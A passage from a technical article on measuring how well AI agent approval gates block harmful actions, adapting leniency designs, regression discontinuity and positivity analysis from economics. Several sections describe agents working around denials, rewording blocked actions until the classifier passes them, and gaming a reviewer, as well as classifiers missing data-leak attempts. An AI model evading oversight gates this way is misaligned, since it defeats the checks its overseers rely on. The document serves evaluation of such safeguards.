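2. Fit a line or curve through the judges' results, giving more weight to judges whose misconduct rates are more precise.
3. Read off the misconduct rate at the point where the curve reaches a release rate of 100%.

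They tried a straight line, a quadratic and a local linear fit, which relies mostly on judges near the point of interest. The last two columns below follow from their figures for released defendants. Subtracting the observed misconduct from the average risk and dividing by the share detained gives the equivalent of block precision.

| Curve | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Implied risk, detained white defendants | Implied risk, detained Black defendants |
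|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 58% | 55% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 49% | 53% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 61% | 67% |

The choice of curve changes the average risk for white defendants by less than 3 percentage points, but it changes the implied risk of those detained by about 12 points, because judges detained fewer than a quarter of white defendants. A gate blocks a much smaller share of cases, so the choice of curve matters much more for the implied risk of blocked actions.

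The choice of curve mattered less for Arnold and colleagues' own question. All three curves imply that most of the 6.8-point gap in release rates remains between defendants who are equally likely to misbehave. The most conservative estimate of the remaining gap, from the local linear fit, is 4.2 points.

In one of several checks on the extrapolation, they predicted each defendant's misconduct from recorded characteristics, which they could do for detained defendants too. They then extrapolated as before, using only the predictions for released defendants, and compared the result with the true average prediction for released and detained defendants together. The 95% interval from the local linear fit included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. An evaluator of a gate could run the same check with a harm model's predictions, but it can't detect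 errors that come from facts missing from the log.

They also calculated bounds on average risk without assuming any curve, which were 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants. With average risk at 34.6% for white defendants, the disparity would disappear only if average risk for Black defendants were 51.6%, close to the top of its range. Using judges with a 90% release rate instead of 80% halved the width of the bounds on average risk and narrowed the range for the disparity from 2–9 points to 4–7. Separate estimates for each borough gave similar results. So did letting judges' behaviour change over time, although those estimates were too imprecise to rule out a disparity of zero.

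### Why the curves fall short for a gate

In the invented example, the evaluator would plot how many harms each approver let through against how many actions it blocked, then extend the curve to zero blocked actions.

| Method | Potentially harmful per 30,000 | Block precision | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 105 | 15% | 8% to 22% |
| Quadratic | 120 | 20% | 0% to 43% |
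| Truth | 150 | 30% | |

Both estimates are too low because approvers tend to block the most obviously dangerous actions first. Of the lenient approver's 150 blocks, 44% stopped something harmful, compared with 18% of the next 150 and 12% of the 150 after that. The straight line holds the share at about 15% down to zero blocks. The quadratic has it rising as approvers get more lenient, but only to 24% for the lenient approver's blocks. No approver made fewer than 150 blocks, so we can't tell from the log how steeply the share rises.

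The confidence intervals don't help much. The straight line's interval excludes the true value because it accounts for chance but not for the error from fitting the wrong curve. The quadratic's interval includes the true value but is nearly as wide as the bounds.

Even the lenient approver, which lets 99.5% of actions run, blocks too many to stand in for one that blocks nothing. We don't observe the outcomes of the actions it blocks, so they leave an uncertainty of half a percentage point in the average risk. Half a percentage point of 30,000 actions is 150, as many as all the potentially harmful actions in the batch. A judge in New York who released 99.5% of defendants would leave the same uncertainty, but it would matter little there because the risk is 35% or 40%.

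An evaluator can avoid choosing a curve by assuming only that additional blocks become less likely to be justified as approvers get stricter. Under this assumption, at least 18% of the lenient approver's 150 blocks, or 27, must have stopped something harmful. There were then at least 111 potentially harmful actions per 30,000, and the range for overall precision becomes 17% to 58%, which rules out the straight line's estimate of 15%. The assumption is plausible for approvers that judge danger reasonably well, but it could fail if the lenient approver mostly blocks actions that break a formal rule.

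### Differences in skill

The estimate that 18% of the middle approver's additional blocks were justified assumes that the middle approver would block everything the lenient one blocks. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains that it means all decision-makers rank cases in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. The assumption fails if decision-makers care about different things, or if some are better than others at recognising the cases that matter.

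Radiologists are a well-studied example. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia. According to the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the study analysed more than 4 million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

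*Selection with Skills*, a seminar abstract by Chan, reports that radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also have higher false omission rates, meaning that a larger share of the patients they clear turn out to have the disease. If radiologists all ranked patients alike, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. In Chan and colleagues' explanation, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so those who are less able to tell which patients have pneumonia diagnose more of them to be safe, and still miss more cases.

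The same could happen with approvers. Suppose a skilled approver blocks 200 of 30,000 actions and lets 50 harms through. A less skilled one, worried about missing something, blocks 400 of an equally dangerous batch and lets 70 through. The formula then gives the share of additional blocks that were justified as (50 − 70)/200, or −10%, which is impossible. The bounds still work. They put the number of potentially harmful actions between 70 and 250, which includes the true 150 if both batches come from the invented company.

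A smaller difference in ranking can go unnoticed because the resulting estimate still looks plausible. Suppose the middle approver would allow 30 of the actions the lenient approver blocked, 15 of them harmful. To have 150 more blocks and 27 fewer harms overall, it must have blocked 180 actions that the lenient approver would have allowed, 42 of them harmful. The true share of harmful actions among those 180 is then 23%, not the estimated 18%.

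*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) proposes weaker assumptions and a test. One of these assumptions, average monotonicity, applies when an evaluator combines many approvers into a single estimate. For each action, the approvers who would let it run must be more lenient on average than those who would block it. In the example, an action that only the strict approver would block meets this condition, but one that only the lenient approver would block does not. If every action meets it, the combined estimate is a proper weighted average over the disputed actions, even if some pairs of approvers rank actions differently.

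Frandsen and colleagues applied their test to pretrial detention in New York. It uses the fact that two decision-makers who rank cases alike and are equally lenient must make the same decisions, so their cases should turn out equally well on average. If two approvers each block 300 actions but one lets 57 harms through and the other lets 25 through, at least one assumption has failed. The test can't show which one, because a difference in the batches or in the approvers' other effects could produce the same gap.

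*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) develops a joint test of the same assumptions, which did considerably better in simulations than less exact tests, and applies it to court data from Philadelphia. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest a simpler check of average monotonicity, which is to look for estimated shares below 0% or above 100%. They warn that it will probably detect only gross violations. It would catch the −10% estimate above, but not the 18% estimate that should have been 23%.

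Extrapolation to zero blocking doesn't require monotonicity. Arnold and colleagues describe a simple model in which judges differ in skill, but a straight line gives the right answer as long as lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average. If average skill changes steadily with leniency, a quadratic gives the right answer. But the model also assumes that risk rises at a constant rate when defendants are ranked from safest to most dangerous. Among the actions a gate reviews, nearly all have almost no risk and the harm is concentrated in a few, so both the line and the quadratic can give wrong answers even if all approvers are equally skilled.

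### When denial messages change what the agent does

A leniency design also requires the exclusion restriction: the approver affects harm only by blocking or allowing the action. Arnold and colleagues consider this reasonable for bail judges, who handle only the bail decision, though they say that nobody can fully test it. Patent examiners may do more than approve or reject an application. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give the example of a slow examiner who leaves a startup uncertain for longer, which could affect its later inventions whether or not it gets the patent.

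An approver that writes denial messages can easily violate this condition, because the agent reads the message and acts on it. Suppose the middle approver's messages tell agents to make a backup before trying anything else, and this prevents 9 harms from later actions that the approver would have allowed anyway. The approver then lets through 48 harms instead of 57, which is 36 fewer than the lenient approver. The evaluator would attribute all 36 to the 150 additional blocks and conclude that 24% of those blocks were justified. If the messages were so terse that agents tried workarounds and caused 9 additional harms, the estimate would be 12%, even though the blocked actions are equally dangerous in both cases. Such differences are plausible, since Sankar and colleagues found that agents repeated fewer blocked calls when the message named the broken rule.

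Even if every approver uses the same denial message, a stricter approver denies more actions and so changes more of what agents do later. If the company assigns whole sessions to approvers, comparing two who use the same message therefore gives the net harm that the stricter one prevents, not the share of its additional blocks that were justified. The invented example avoids this problem because every batch contains exactly 150 potentially harmful actions, including workarounds.

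Human reviewers can also affect harm through delay. If a reviewer approves a deletion an hour after the agent proposed it, somebody may have saved new files in the folder by then. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest testing whether patent examiners who approve more also take more or less time. An evaluator could likewise compare reviewers' response times and the wording of their denials. A company could assign denial messages at random, separately from approvers, and compare approvers among sessions assigned the same message.

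### Review queues, model versions and inconsistent verdicts

None of these studies looked at AI agents, so the applications below are inferences from courts, hospitals and patent offices.

Sending each request to the first available reviewer resembles how some parts of the US patent office assign applications. Reviewers on the night shift may see different work from those on the day shift, so the evaluator should compare reviewers who served the same queue at the same time. Similarly, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared patent examiners within the same technology group and year, using 32,514 first-time applications from startups. They checked eight recorded characteristics of the applications and found an imbalance significant at the 5% level in only one.

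When there are dozens of reviewers and each sees few requests, a reviewer's measured leniency partly reflects which requests they happened to get. Someone who reviewed only 20 requests, one of them a blatant attempt to wipe a server, will seem stricter than a colleague who saw no such request. The standard statistical method, two-stage least squares, then reproduces some of the selection bias that the design should remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator called UJIVE, which leaves out each case when calculating the leniency of that case's decision-maker. In their patent data, the standard method's margins of error were a quarter to a third as large as UJIVE's, which they attribute to a flaw in the standard method rather than better precision.

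Some handovers between approvers are not random. Claude Code's fallback to manual approval, for example, gives the user the sessions that the classifier rated riskiest. Comparing harm under the user with harm under the classifier would therefore make the user look worse.

To compare versions of a model, the company would have to run them side by side and assign sessions to them at random. The cleanest comparison uses a single classifier with several cutoffs, because monotonicity then holds as long as the scores are consistent. A newer model might be both stricter and more skilled than the old one, in which case monotonicity would probably fail.

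Monotonicity is easier to check for gates than for courts, because an evaluator can run both the lenient and the strict model on the same recorded inputs and count the actions that only the lenient one would block. Judges rarely decide the same case separately. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite one exception, a 2026 study by Sigstad of court cases that went to panels of judges. The judges' votes often violated monotonicity, but not by enough to bias the estimates substantially.

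A classifier that sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input creates a natural experiment without a second approver. Suppose an evaluator replays the recorded inputs many times and finds 400 actions that the classifier blocks in a quarter of the replays. In the log, it blocked 100 of them and let 300 run, and 12 of the 300 caused harm. Which of the 400 ran was random, so about 4% of the 100 blocked actions would have caused harm too. This holds even if facts missing from the log made some of the actions more dangerous, because those facts couldn't have influenced the verdict.

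The replay has to use the same model version and settings as the original decision. The evaluator should also count only the agent's first attempt at each action. An agent that keeps retrying will eventually get a favourable verdict, so persistent agents would be overrepresented among the executed actions, and they may also do more damage. The method works only for borderline actions, since an action that the classifier blocks on every replay has no executed counterpart.

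## Regression discontinuity at the blocking cutoff

Some gates give each action a risk score and block every action whose score reaches a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, an action scored 0.799 runs and one scored 0.801 doesn't, although the two are probably about equally dangerous. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below such a cutoff. Economists use it to study scholarships and selective schools. With a gate, it can estimate either how dangerous the blocked actions near the cutoff were or how blocking them affected the rest of the session.

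### Two estimates from the same cutoff

Let $Z$ be an action's risk score and $c$ the cutoff. The log has no step outcomes at or above $c$. To estimate how often actions at the cutoff would cause harm, the evaluator follows the harm rate among executed actions up to $c$ and assumes that it doesn't jump there:

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid Z=c) = \lim_{z\uparrow c} P(Y=1 \mid Z=z).$$

This estimate is the block precision for actions that only just reached the cutoff. It uses data from only one side of the cutoff, so we can't confirm it from the log.

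Session outcomes, which cover everything up to the end of the agent's run, exist on both sides. If $S$ is the number of harms in the session, the jump in its average at the cutoff estimates how many harms a block prevents:

$$E[S^{B=0} - S^{B=1} \mid Z=c] = \lim_{z\uparrow c} E[S \mid Z=z] - \lim_{z\downarrow c} E[S \mid Z=z].$$

An evaluator fits one line to the sessions just below the cutoff and another to those just above, then measures the gap between the lines at $c$. According to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023), the gap equals the average effect at the cutoff if both average potential outcomes are continuous there. This condition fails if something besides the block changes at 0.80. For example, if a score of 0.80 also alerts an engineer, who then watches the rest of the session, the gap also includes any harm the engineer prevents.

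Sometimes reaching the cutoff makes a block more likely but not certain. A deny rule may stop an action with a low score, and a user's explicit request may let one with a high score run. Statisticians call this a fuzzy design, and divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of a block:

$$\frac{\lim_{z\uparrow c} E[S \mid Z=z] - \lim_{z\downarrow c} E[S \mid Z=z]}{\lim_{z\downarrow c} P(B=1 \mid Z=z) - \lim_{z\uparrow c} P(B=1 \mid Z=z)}.$$

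The ratio applies to actions that the gate blocks only because their score reached the cutoff, assuming that reaching the cutoff never causes an action to run.

The same ratio gives block precision for these actions if the evaluator replaces $S$ with harm done by the scored action itself, which is zero whenever the gate blocks that action. Suppose the gate blocks 10% of actions just below the cutoff and 90% just above, while the share of actions that run and cause harm falls from 6% to 1%. Then (6 − 1)/(90 − 10), or about 6%, of the additional blocks stopped a harmful action. The calculation is the same for two approvers who differ in leniency.

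### Scores in the invented example

Suppose that a single gate with a cutoff of 0.80 handles all 90,000 actions in the invented example. The totals stay the same, with 900 blocks, 180 executed harms and 270 harmful actions among those blocked. Near the cutoff, the scores look like this:

| Score | Actions | Decision | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 to 0.76 | 100 | Executed | 5 | 5% |
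| 0.76 to 0.78 | 100 | Executed | 6 | 6% |
| 0.78 to 0.80 | 100 | Executed | 7 | 7% |
| 0.80 to 0.82 | 100 | Blocked | About 8 (straight line) | 8% |
| 0.82 to 1.00 | 800 | Blocked | About 104 (straight line) | 13% |

The harm rate rises by one percentage point per band, so a straight line reaches 7.5% at the cutoff and 8% in the middle of the next band. About 8 of the 100 blocked actions scored 0.80 to 0.82 would therefore have been harmful. The estimate is reasonable because it extends the line by only one band, but with so few actions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at the cutoff is about 2% to 13%.

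Extending the line to the other 800 blocked actions is much riskier. If their scores are spread evenly up to 1.00, the line implies a harm rate of 13% among them and an overall block precision of 12%, compared with the true 30%. If the estimate of 8 is right for the first band, 262 of the other 800 were harmful, or 33%, so the true harm rate must rise much faster at high scores than it does below the cutoff. A logistic curve fits the three executed bands to within a tenth of a percentage point and implies a precision of about 18%. An analyst who sees outcomes only for executed actions can't tell which curve is better, or that both precision estimates are too low.

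Blocking actions near the cutoff also prevents fewer than 7.5 harms per 100 blocks, because agents sometimes work around a block. In the example, agents caused the same harm another way after a fifth of the blocks on harmful actions, and caused a new harm after 9 of the 630 blocks on harmless ones. If the same rates hold at the cutoff, 100 blocks stop 7.5 harmful actions, but 1.5 of those harms happen anyway and workarounds after harmless actions are blocked add another 1.3. The session estimate would then be 4.7 harms prevented per 100 blocks. Workarounds matter more here than in the example as a whole because most blocks near the cutoff stop harmless actions.

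A jump of 4.7 harms per 100 sessions is hard to detect. Even if the sessions contain no other harm, comparing 100 sessions on each side of the cutoff gives an interval from about −1 to 11.

### Deleted comments on Facebook

The closest large study of an automated gate examines people's comments rather than agents' actions. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) analysed 412 million English comments that adult US users posted on Facebook from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that reached one threshold unless readers changed a display setting. It deleted comments that reached a higher threshold and warned their writers.

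The design was fuzzy because user reports could trigger deletion of comments below the threshold, and other systems exempted some comments above it. For each user and each discussion thread, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment scored within 0.05 of a threshold and counted what happened afterwards. They measured later rule-breaking by the number of comments Facebook hid or deleted. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold and chose the bandwidth, the range of scores to include, with a standard formula that balances bias against noise.

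In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion reduced the number of later rule-breaking comments by 0.95 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.59), from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. The reduction was still 0.88 without counting the person whose comment Facebook had deleted, so other people in the thread also broke the rules less. The effect was not significant in longer threads.

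In the week after a deletion, users with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted, compared with an average of 0.23 just below the threshold. Over 28 days the reduction was 0.19. They also posted 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but only 2.0 fewer over 28 days. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The conclusion about commenting is less certain, because the 28-day interval runs from 10 fewer comments to 6 more.

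Hiding comments had no significant effect on anything they measured. For users with no recent violations, the first-week estimate covers 723,278 users and is precise enough to rule out a reduction a tenth as large as the one from deletion. However, hiding happened at a lower threshold, where comments were milder, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it might have a stronger effect elsewhere. They also point out that comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding, and deletion might look more effective compared with doing nothing. The results come from one country and one platform.

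Because the study counts only what Facebook hid or deleted, a user who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. An evaluator of an agent gate should therefore look for damage later in the session instead of counting later blocks. The study also doesn't show what share of deleted comments broke the rules, which would correspond to block precision.

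Its way of choosing cases would work well for agents. A session may contain several actions with scores near the cutoff, and blocking the first can affect whether the others happen. Using only the first such action in each session avoids treating the effects of an earlier block as background conditions for a later one.

### Bandwidth, balance and bunching

A narrow bandwidth leaves few actions to compare, while a wide one includes actions that differ more in how dangerous they are. An evaluator should repeat the analysis with several bandwidths and report all the results. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this for four of their estimates and found that small changes in bandwidth made little difference to the results.

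Another check compares recorded features on each side of the cutoff, such as the type of command, the team, or whether the user asked for the action. The log has these features for blocked actions too, so the check works even for the step estimate. If users had requested 60% of the actions just below the cutoff but only 30% of those just above, the two groups wouldn't be comparable. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for jumps in commenting and rule-breaking before the scored comment, which deletion couldn't have affected, and found no significant jumps. The corresponding check for a gate is to look for a jump in harm earlier in the session.

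A problem can also show up in the scores. If people can adjust them, more cases than expected may land just on the favourable side of the cutoff, which is called bunching. McCrary's density test (2008) checks whether the number of cases per unit of score jumps at the cutoff. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) also describes a simpler binomial test, which counts the cases in a narrow window on each side and checks whether chance could explain the split.

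Facebook users could in principle reword a comment until it scored below the threshold, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues didn't consider this a credible threat, and the density test showed no sign of it. Manipulation is a more serious concern with agents because they can retry a denied action within seconds. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors for cases where Codex tries to game its reviewer.

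Suppose agents in the example reword 40 denied actions so that they score between 0.78 and 0.80. That band then contains 140 actions, while the band just above the cutoff contains 100. If an action were equally likely to land in either band, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. If 8 of the 40 reworded actions cause harm, the band's harm rate rises from 7% to 11%, and the straight-line estimate of harmful actions among the 100 blocked just above the cutoff rises from 8 to about 13. Retries can also lower the estimate if the agent responds to the denial by choosing a truly safer action.

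Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, stress that regression discontinuity remains valid when subjects partly influence their scores, but not when they control them precisely. A student can raise an exam score by studying but can't choose the exact mark. An agent that never sees its score has only partial influence over the score of any one attempt. But if it keeps rewording the action until one version passes, the version that runs always scores below the cutoff, as if the agent had controlled the score precisely.

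The best remedy is to link attempts to achieve the same effect and analyse only the first. If the log can't link them, the evaluator can drop the actions closest to the cutoff. *Limitless Regression Discontinuity* (2014) describes repeating this until the remaining data pass the density test. Dropping actions makes the step estimate much less precise. Without the band from 0.78 to 0.80, the estimate at the cutoff is still 7.5%, but its interval widens to between 0% and 21%.

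Agents may be rewording actions even if the distribution of scores is smooth, since a new wording could cut a score from 0.85 to 0.30 without causing bunching near the cutoff. Bunching can also occur without rewording, because language models asked for a score often favour round numbers. A cluster of actions at exactly 0.80 may not be evidence of rewording if similar clusters appear at 0.70 and 0.75.

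### Estimating harm farther above the cutoff

Angrist and Rokkanen (2015), in *Wanna Get Away?*, tried to estimate effects far from the cutoff at Boston's selective public schools, which admit students using a combination of test scores and grades. They wanted to know how the schools affect strong applicants as well as those who barely get in. Extending fitted curves gave mostly imprecise estimates, which changed with the type of curve, much as the 12% and 18% above did.

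They got steadier results by using other information about the applicants. Their assumption, written here for a gate with recorded features $X$, is

$$E[Y^* \mid Z, X] = E[Y^* \mid X].$$

This means that among actions with the same features, the score no longer predicts harm. An evaluator could then estimate the harm rate of a blocked action from executed actions with the same features but lower scores. Among ninth-grade applicants in Boston, controlling for earlier test results and demographics largely removed the link between admission rank and later achievement. Angrist and Rokkanen found that the most selective school made little difference even to applicants well above its cutoff. They estimated that the least selective school improves English scores by almost a fifth of a standard deviation, including for applicants who fell well short of admission.

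The assumption suits a gate badly, because there is no reason to block actions based on a score that adds nothing to the recorded features. *Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity* (2025) makes this objection more generally, noting that the assumption makes the decision depend on a variable that can't predict who benefits. That can be true of school admission, where a strong applicant may gain no more from a school than a weaker one, but not of a good gate, whose score is supposed to predict harm. Angrist and Rokkanen could also check the assumption on both sides of the cutoff, while an evaluator of step outcomes can check it only below. Alternatively, an evaluator can assume a limit on how fast the harm rate changes with the score, which gives a range instead of a single value.

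Different cutoffs for different teams provide better evidence. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) assumes that the difference between two groups stays the same at every score between their cutoffs. Suppose one team's gate blocks at 0.80 and another's at 0.90. Just below 0.80, 7% of the first team's actions and 5% of the second team's cause harm. If 9% of the second team's actions between 0.80 and 0.90 cause harm, adding the 2-point difference gives an estimate of 11% for the first team's blocked actions in that range. This method can't estimate harm above 0.90, where both gates block.

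### Moving the cutoff

A company can learn about blocked actions directly by raising the cutoff. If the company in the example moves it from 0.80 to 0.82, actions like the 100 in the first blocked band start to run, and the log records their outcomes. If 8 cause harm, the straight line was right for that band, but the company had to let those 8 harms happen to find out.

Loosening the cutoff would raise the harm rate among all executed actions only from 0.20% to 0.21%, even though the newly allowed actions cause harm about 40 times as often as the average. The evaluator therefore has to report the harm rate for the newly allowed actions separately.

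Meta has made a change like this on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves code changes without human review if they pass a series of checks. One check is a machine-learned score for the risk that a change will cause a production incident. Meta relaxed the limit on this score so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

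These comparisons don't show whether the new limit was safe, because RADAR handles changes that were less risky to begin with. The incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would be more informative. Meta can calculate this more easily than most gate operators, because human reviewers approve many of the changes that RADAR rejects. Meta therefore has outcomes for this band from before and after it moved the limit. Adams and colleagues also report that each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, which would allow the comparison between teams described above.

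Moving a cutoff may also change how people or agents behave, and a comparison at the cutoff misses this effect. Imai and colleagues show this with an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about $10 if they scored in the top 15% on an exam. At the cutoff, receiving the award seemed to improve results in the following grade. But the demanding target itself had a negative effect more than twice as large, perhaps because it discouraged students, so the programme appears to have lowered achievement overall. Separating the two effects requires an assumption about how students' ranks would compare with and without the programme, so the estimates are less certain than those from a simple experiment.

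An agent that starts each session afresh won't respond to a cutoff it has never encountered. It may respond after a denial, though, and training a model with the gate switched on may teach it which actions pass. An action scored 0.81 after the cutoff changes might then differ from one scored 0.81 before. A company can account for this by randomly assigning sessions to the old or new cutoff and comparing harm between the two groups, counting every session. If the agents learn through training, the company would also have to train them separately under each cutoff.

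### Whether a yes-or-no verdict contains a usable score

Regression discontinuity needs a score with many possible values, recorded for every action, and a cutoff that determines or strongly affects the decision. Meta's risk score meets these requirements, but gates based on language models often don't, even if their verdicts come with a number.

According to the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, an early version of OpenAI's reviewer for Codex automatically approved an action only if its risk score was below 80. But if the reviewer's instructions mention the cutoff, the model can reach a verdict first and then pick a score to match. Requests scored 79 and 81 would then differ because one was judged acceptable and the other was not. Such precise control over the score invalidates the method. A company can reduce this risk by leaving the cutoff out of the instructions and applying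 it afterwards in ordinary code.

The reviewer also considers what the user authorised, so an evaluator with access to scores would need to compare requests with the same level of authorisation or use the fuzzy ratio.

Auto mode in Claude Code is difficult for a different reason, which is that the classifier's second pass overturns most of the first pass's flags. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might output, so the first pass's probability of "yes" could serve as a score if somebody saved it. In Anthropic's March test on employee traffic, again treating every call as harmless, the first pass flagged 8.5% of calls and the second cleared about 19 in 20 of those. Reaching the first pass's cutoff might therefore raise the chance of a block from zero to about 5%, and probably less for borderline calls. The estimate is divided by this increase, and dividing by 0.05 multiplies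 any chance error in the numerator by 20, so the estimate would need a very large log.

The probability the model assigns to its second-pass verdict is unlikely to help either. The model's written reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model outputs it, so most probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, with few actions near any cutoff.

A company could create a better score by running the second pass 25 times on each flagged action and blocking the action if at least 13 runs voted to block it. Actions with 12 and 13 votes would be very similar, and chance would partly determine which of them ran. The votes would be independent only if each run reasoned afresh, without seeing the earlier votes.

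## Actions that are always blocked

Comparing approvers, or actions on either side of a cutoff, works only if some actions of the relevant kind have run. But in the invented example, half of the 900 blocked actions were ones that no approver would have allowed.

### Structural gaps and chance gaps

Positivity requires every kind of action to have some chance of running. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, divide this condition into two parts. The first concerns how the gate works, and the second concerns what happened to end up in a log of $n$ actions:

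$$P(B=0 \mid X=x) \ge \varepsilon > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat P_n(B=0 \mid X=x) > 0.$$

A deny rule violates the first condition, however long the log is. The second condition can fail by chance. If a gate allows 1% of requests of some kind and the log contains 15 such requests, there is an 86% chance that the gate blocked all 15. With 300 requests, the chance that it blocked them all drops to about 5%. Zivich and colleagues call a structural gap a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data wouldn't fill it, and a chance gap a problem of estimability.

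Medicine has structural gaps too. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for them, so their records can't show how well the drugs would have worked. In *DOLCE*, Tamano (2025) notes that such gaps are common in automated decision systems because these systems often enforce eligibility rules or safety constraints.

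Both kinds of gap appear in a log as several blocks and no executions. Telling them apart takes information from outside the log, which is often easy to get for a gate. An evaluator can read the deny rules or replay a classifier on the recorded inputs.

Some actions that are meant to be blocked every time still occasionally get through. Doctors don't knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, but mistakes happen, so the chance isn't exactly zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation. Similarly, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service, but it missed some of Anthropic's synthetic attempts to leak data. Real leaks that get past it would be ones it failed to detect, and these may do more or less damage than the ones it blocks.

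### Why reweighting fails

Reweighting counts each executed harm $(1-e)/e$ times, where $e$ is the chance that an action of that kind runs. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests of one kind, and a fifth of them would cause harm:

| Chance of running | Expected to run | Expected harms | Weight on each harm | Harmful among the blocked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 99 | 198 |
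| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 | 999 | 200 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 200 |

In the first three rows, multiplying the expected harms by the weight gives the right answer. But a real log contains a whole number of harms, not 0.2. At a 0.1% chance of running, about 82% of logs would contain no executed harm and give an estimate of 0, while the rest would give 999 or more. The estimates are right on average, but each one is far from 200.

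When a kind of action is always blocked, there are no executed actions to reweight. The sum therefore leaves out all 1,000 requests, which has the same effect as assuming they were harmless. A doubly robust estimate includes them, but Tamano notes that its bias then depends on the outcome model's errors for these unsupported actions.

Statisticians often limit extreme weights. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes truncation, which replaces very small probabilities with a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 10%, no harm can count more than 9 times. The two harms expected when actions have a 1% chance of running then give an estimate of 18 instead of 198. Truncation makes the estimate more stable, but in this case much too low.

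### Splitting the 900 blocks

If each stricter approver in the invented example blocks everything the more lenient ones do, the earlier comparison of executed harms shows that 27 of the middle approver's 150 additional blocks stopped something harmful, as did 18 of the strict approver's next 150. In its own batch, the strict approver also blocked 150 actions like the middle approver's additional ones. The middle approver's 150 additional blocks and these 150 similar ones together contain 54 harmful actions among 300 blocks.

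| Who would block the action | Blocks | Harmful, according to the log | Harmful (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strict approver | 150 | 18 | 18 |
| The middle and strict approvers | 300 | 54 | 54 |
| All three | 450 | 0 to 450 | 198 |
| Total | 900 | 72 to 522 | 270 |

Of the 450 disputed blocks, 72 (16%) were justified. For the 450 actions that every approver blocks, the true share of justified blocks is 44%, but the log is consistent with any share from 0% to 100%. Comparing the approvers could therefore only narrow overall block precision to between 8% and 58%.

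Suppose the evaluator can replay all three approvers and work out which would block each action. Reweighting then gives 72 harmful actions, and dividing by all 900 blocks gives a precision of 8%. This figure is a lower bound on the precision, not an ordinary estimate.

A log ten times as long would narrow the 95% interval for the disputed actions from about 7–25% to about 13–19%, but the range for the always-blocked actions would still be 0% to 100%.

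### Why the largest losses may be in the gap

Counting harms understates the problem if the always-blocked actions are also the most damaging. This seems likely, because people write absolute rules for outcomes they won't accept even once. Anthropic's severity scale gives its top score of 10 to company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking a company's entire source code. Anthropic's classifier is also designed never to approve sending code to an outside service.

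Suppose that, on average, a harmful disputed action costs the company in the example $1,000 and a harmful always-blocked action costs $20,000. Blocking the disputed actions prevented 72 × $1,000 = $72,000 of losses, and blocking the others prevented 198 × $20,000 = $3.96 million. The always-blocked actions account for 73% of the prevented harms but 98% of the prevented losses.

Without the hidden column, an evaluator could conclude only that the gate prevented between $72,000 and $9.07 million of losses. Even that range depends on assuming the $20,000 figure, which the company can't estimate from executed cases because it has none.

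Always-blocked actions aren't necessarily severe. A broad default rule can stop thousands of trivial actions, and almost half of the blocks in the *POLAR* tests came from such a rule. Evaluators should therefore report severity separately for each rule.

### Limiting how fast harm can change

One response is to assume that similar actions have similar harm rates, even across the boundary between what the gate sometimes allows and what it never does. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this assumption into bounds. Write $m(x)$ for the harm rate of actions with features $x$, and $d(x,x')$ for the distance between two sets of features. They assume that

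$$|m(x)-m(x')| \le L\,d(x,x'),$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate of change the evaluator considers possible. For an always-blocked action $x$, each supported action $x_j$ then gives a lower and an upper limit, and the evaluator keeps the tightest of each:

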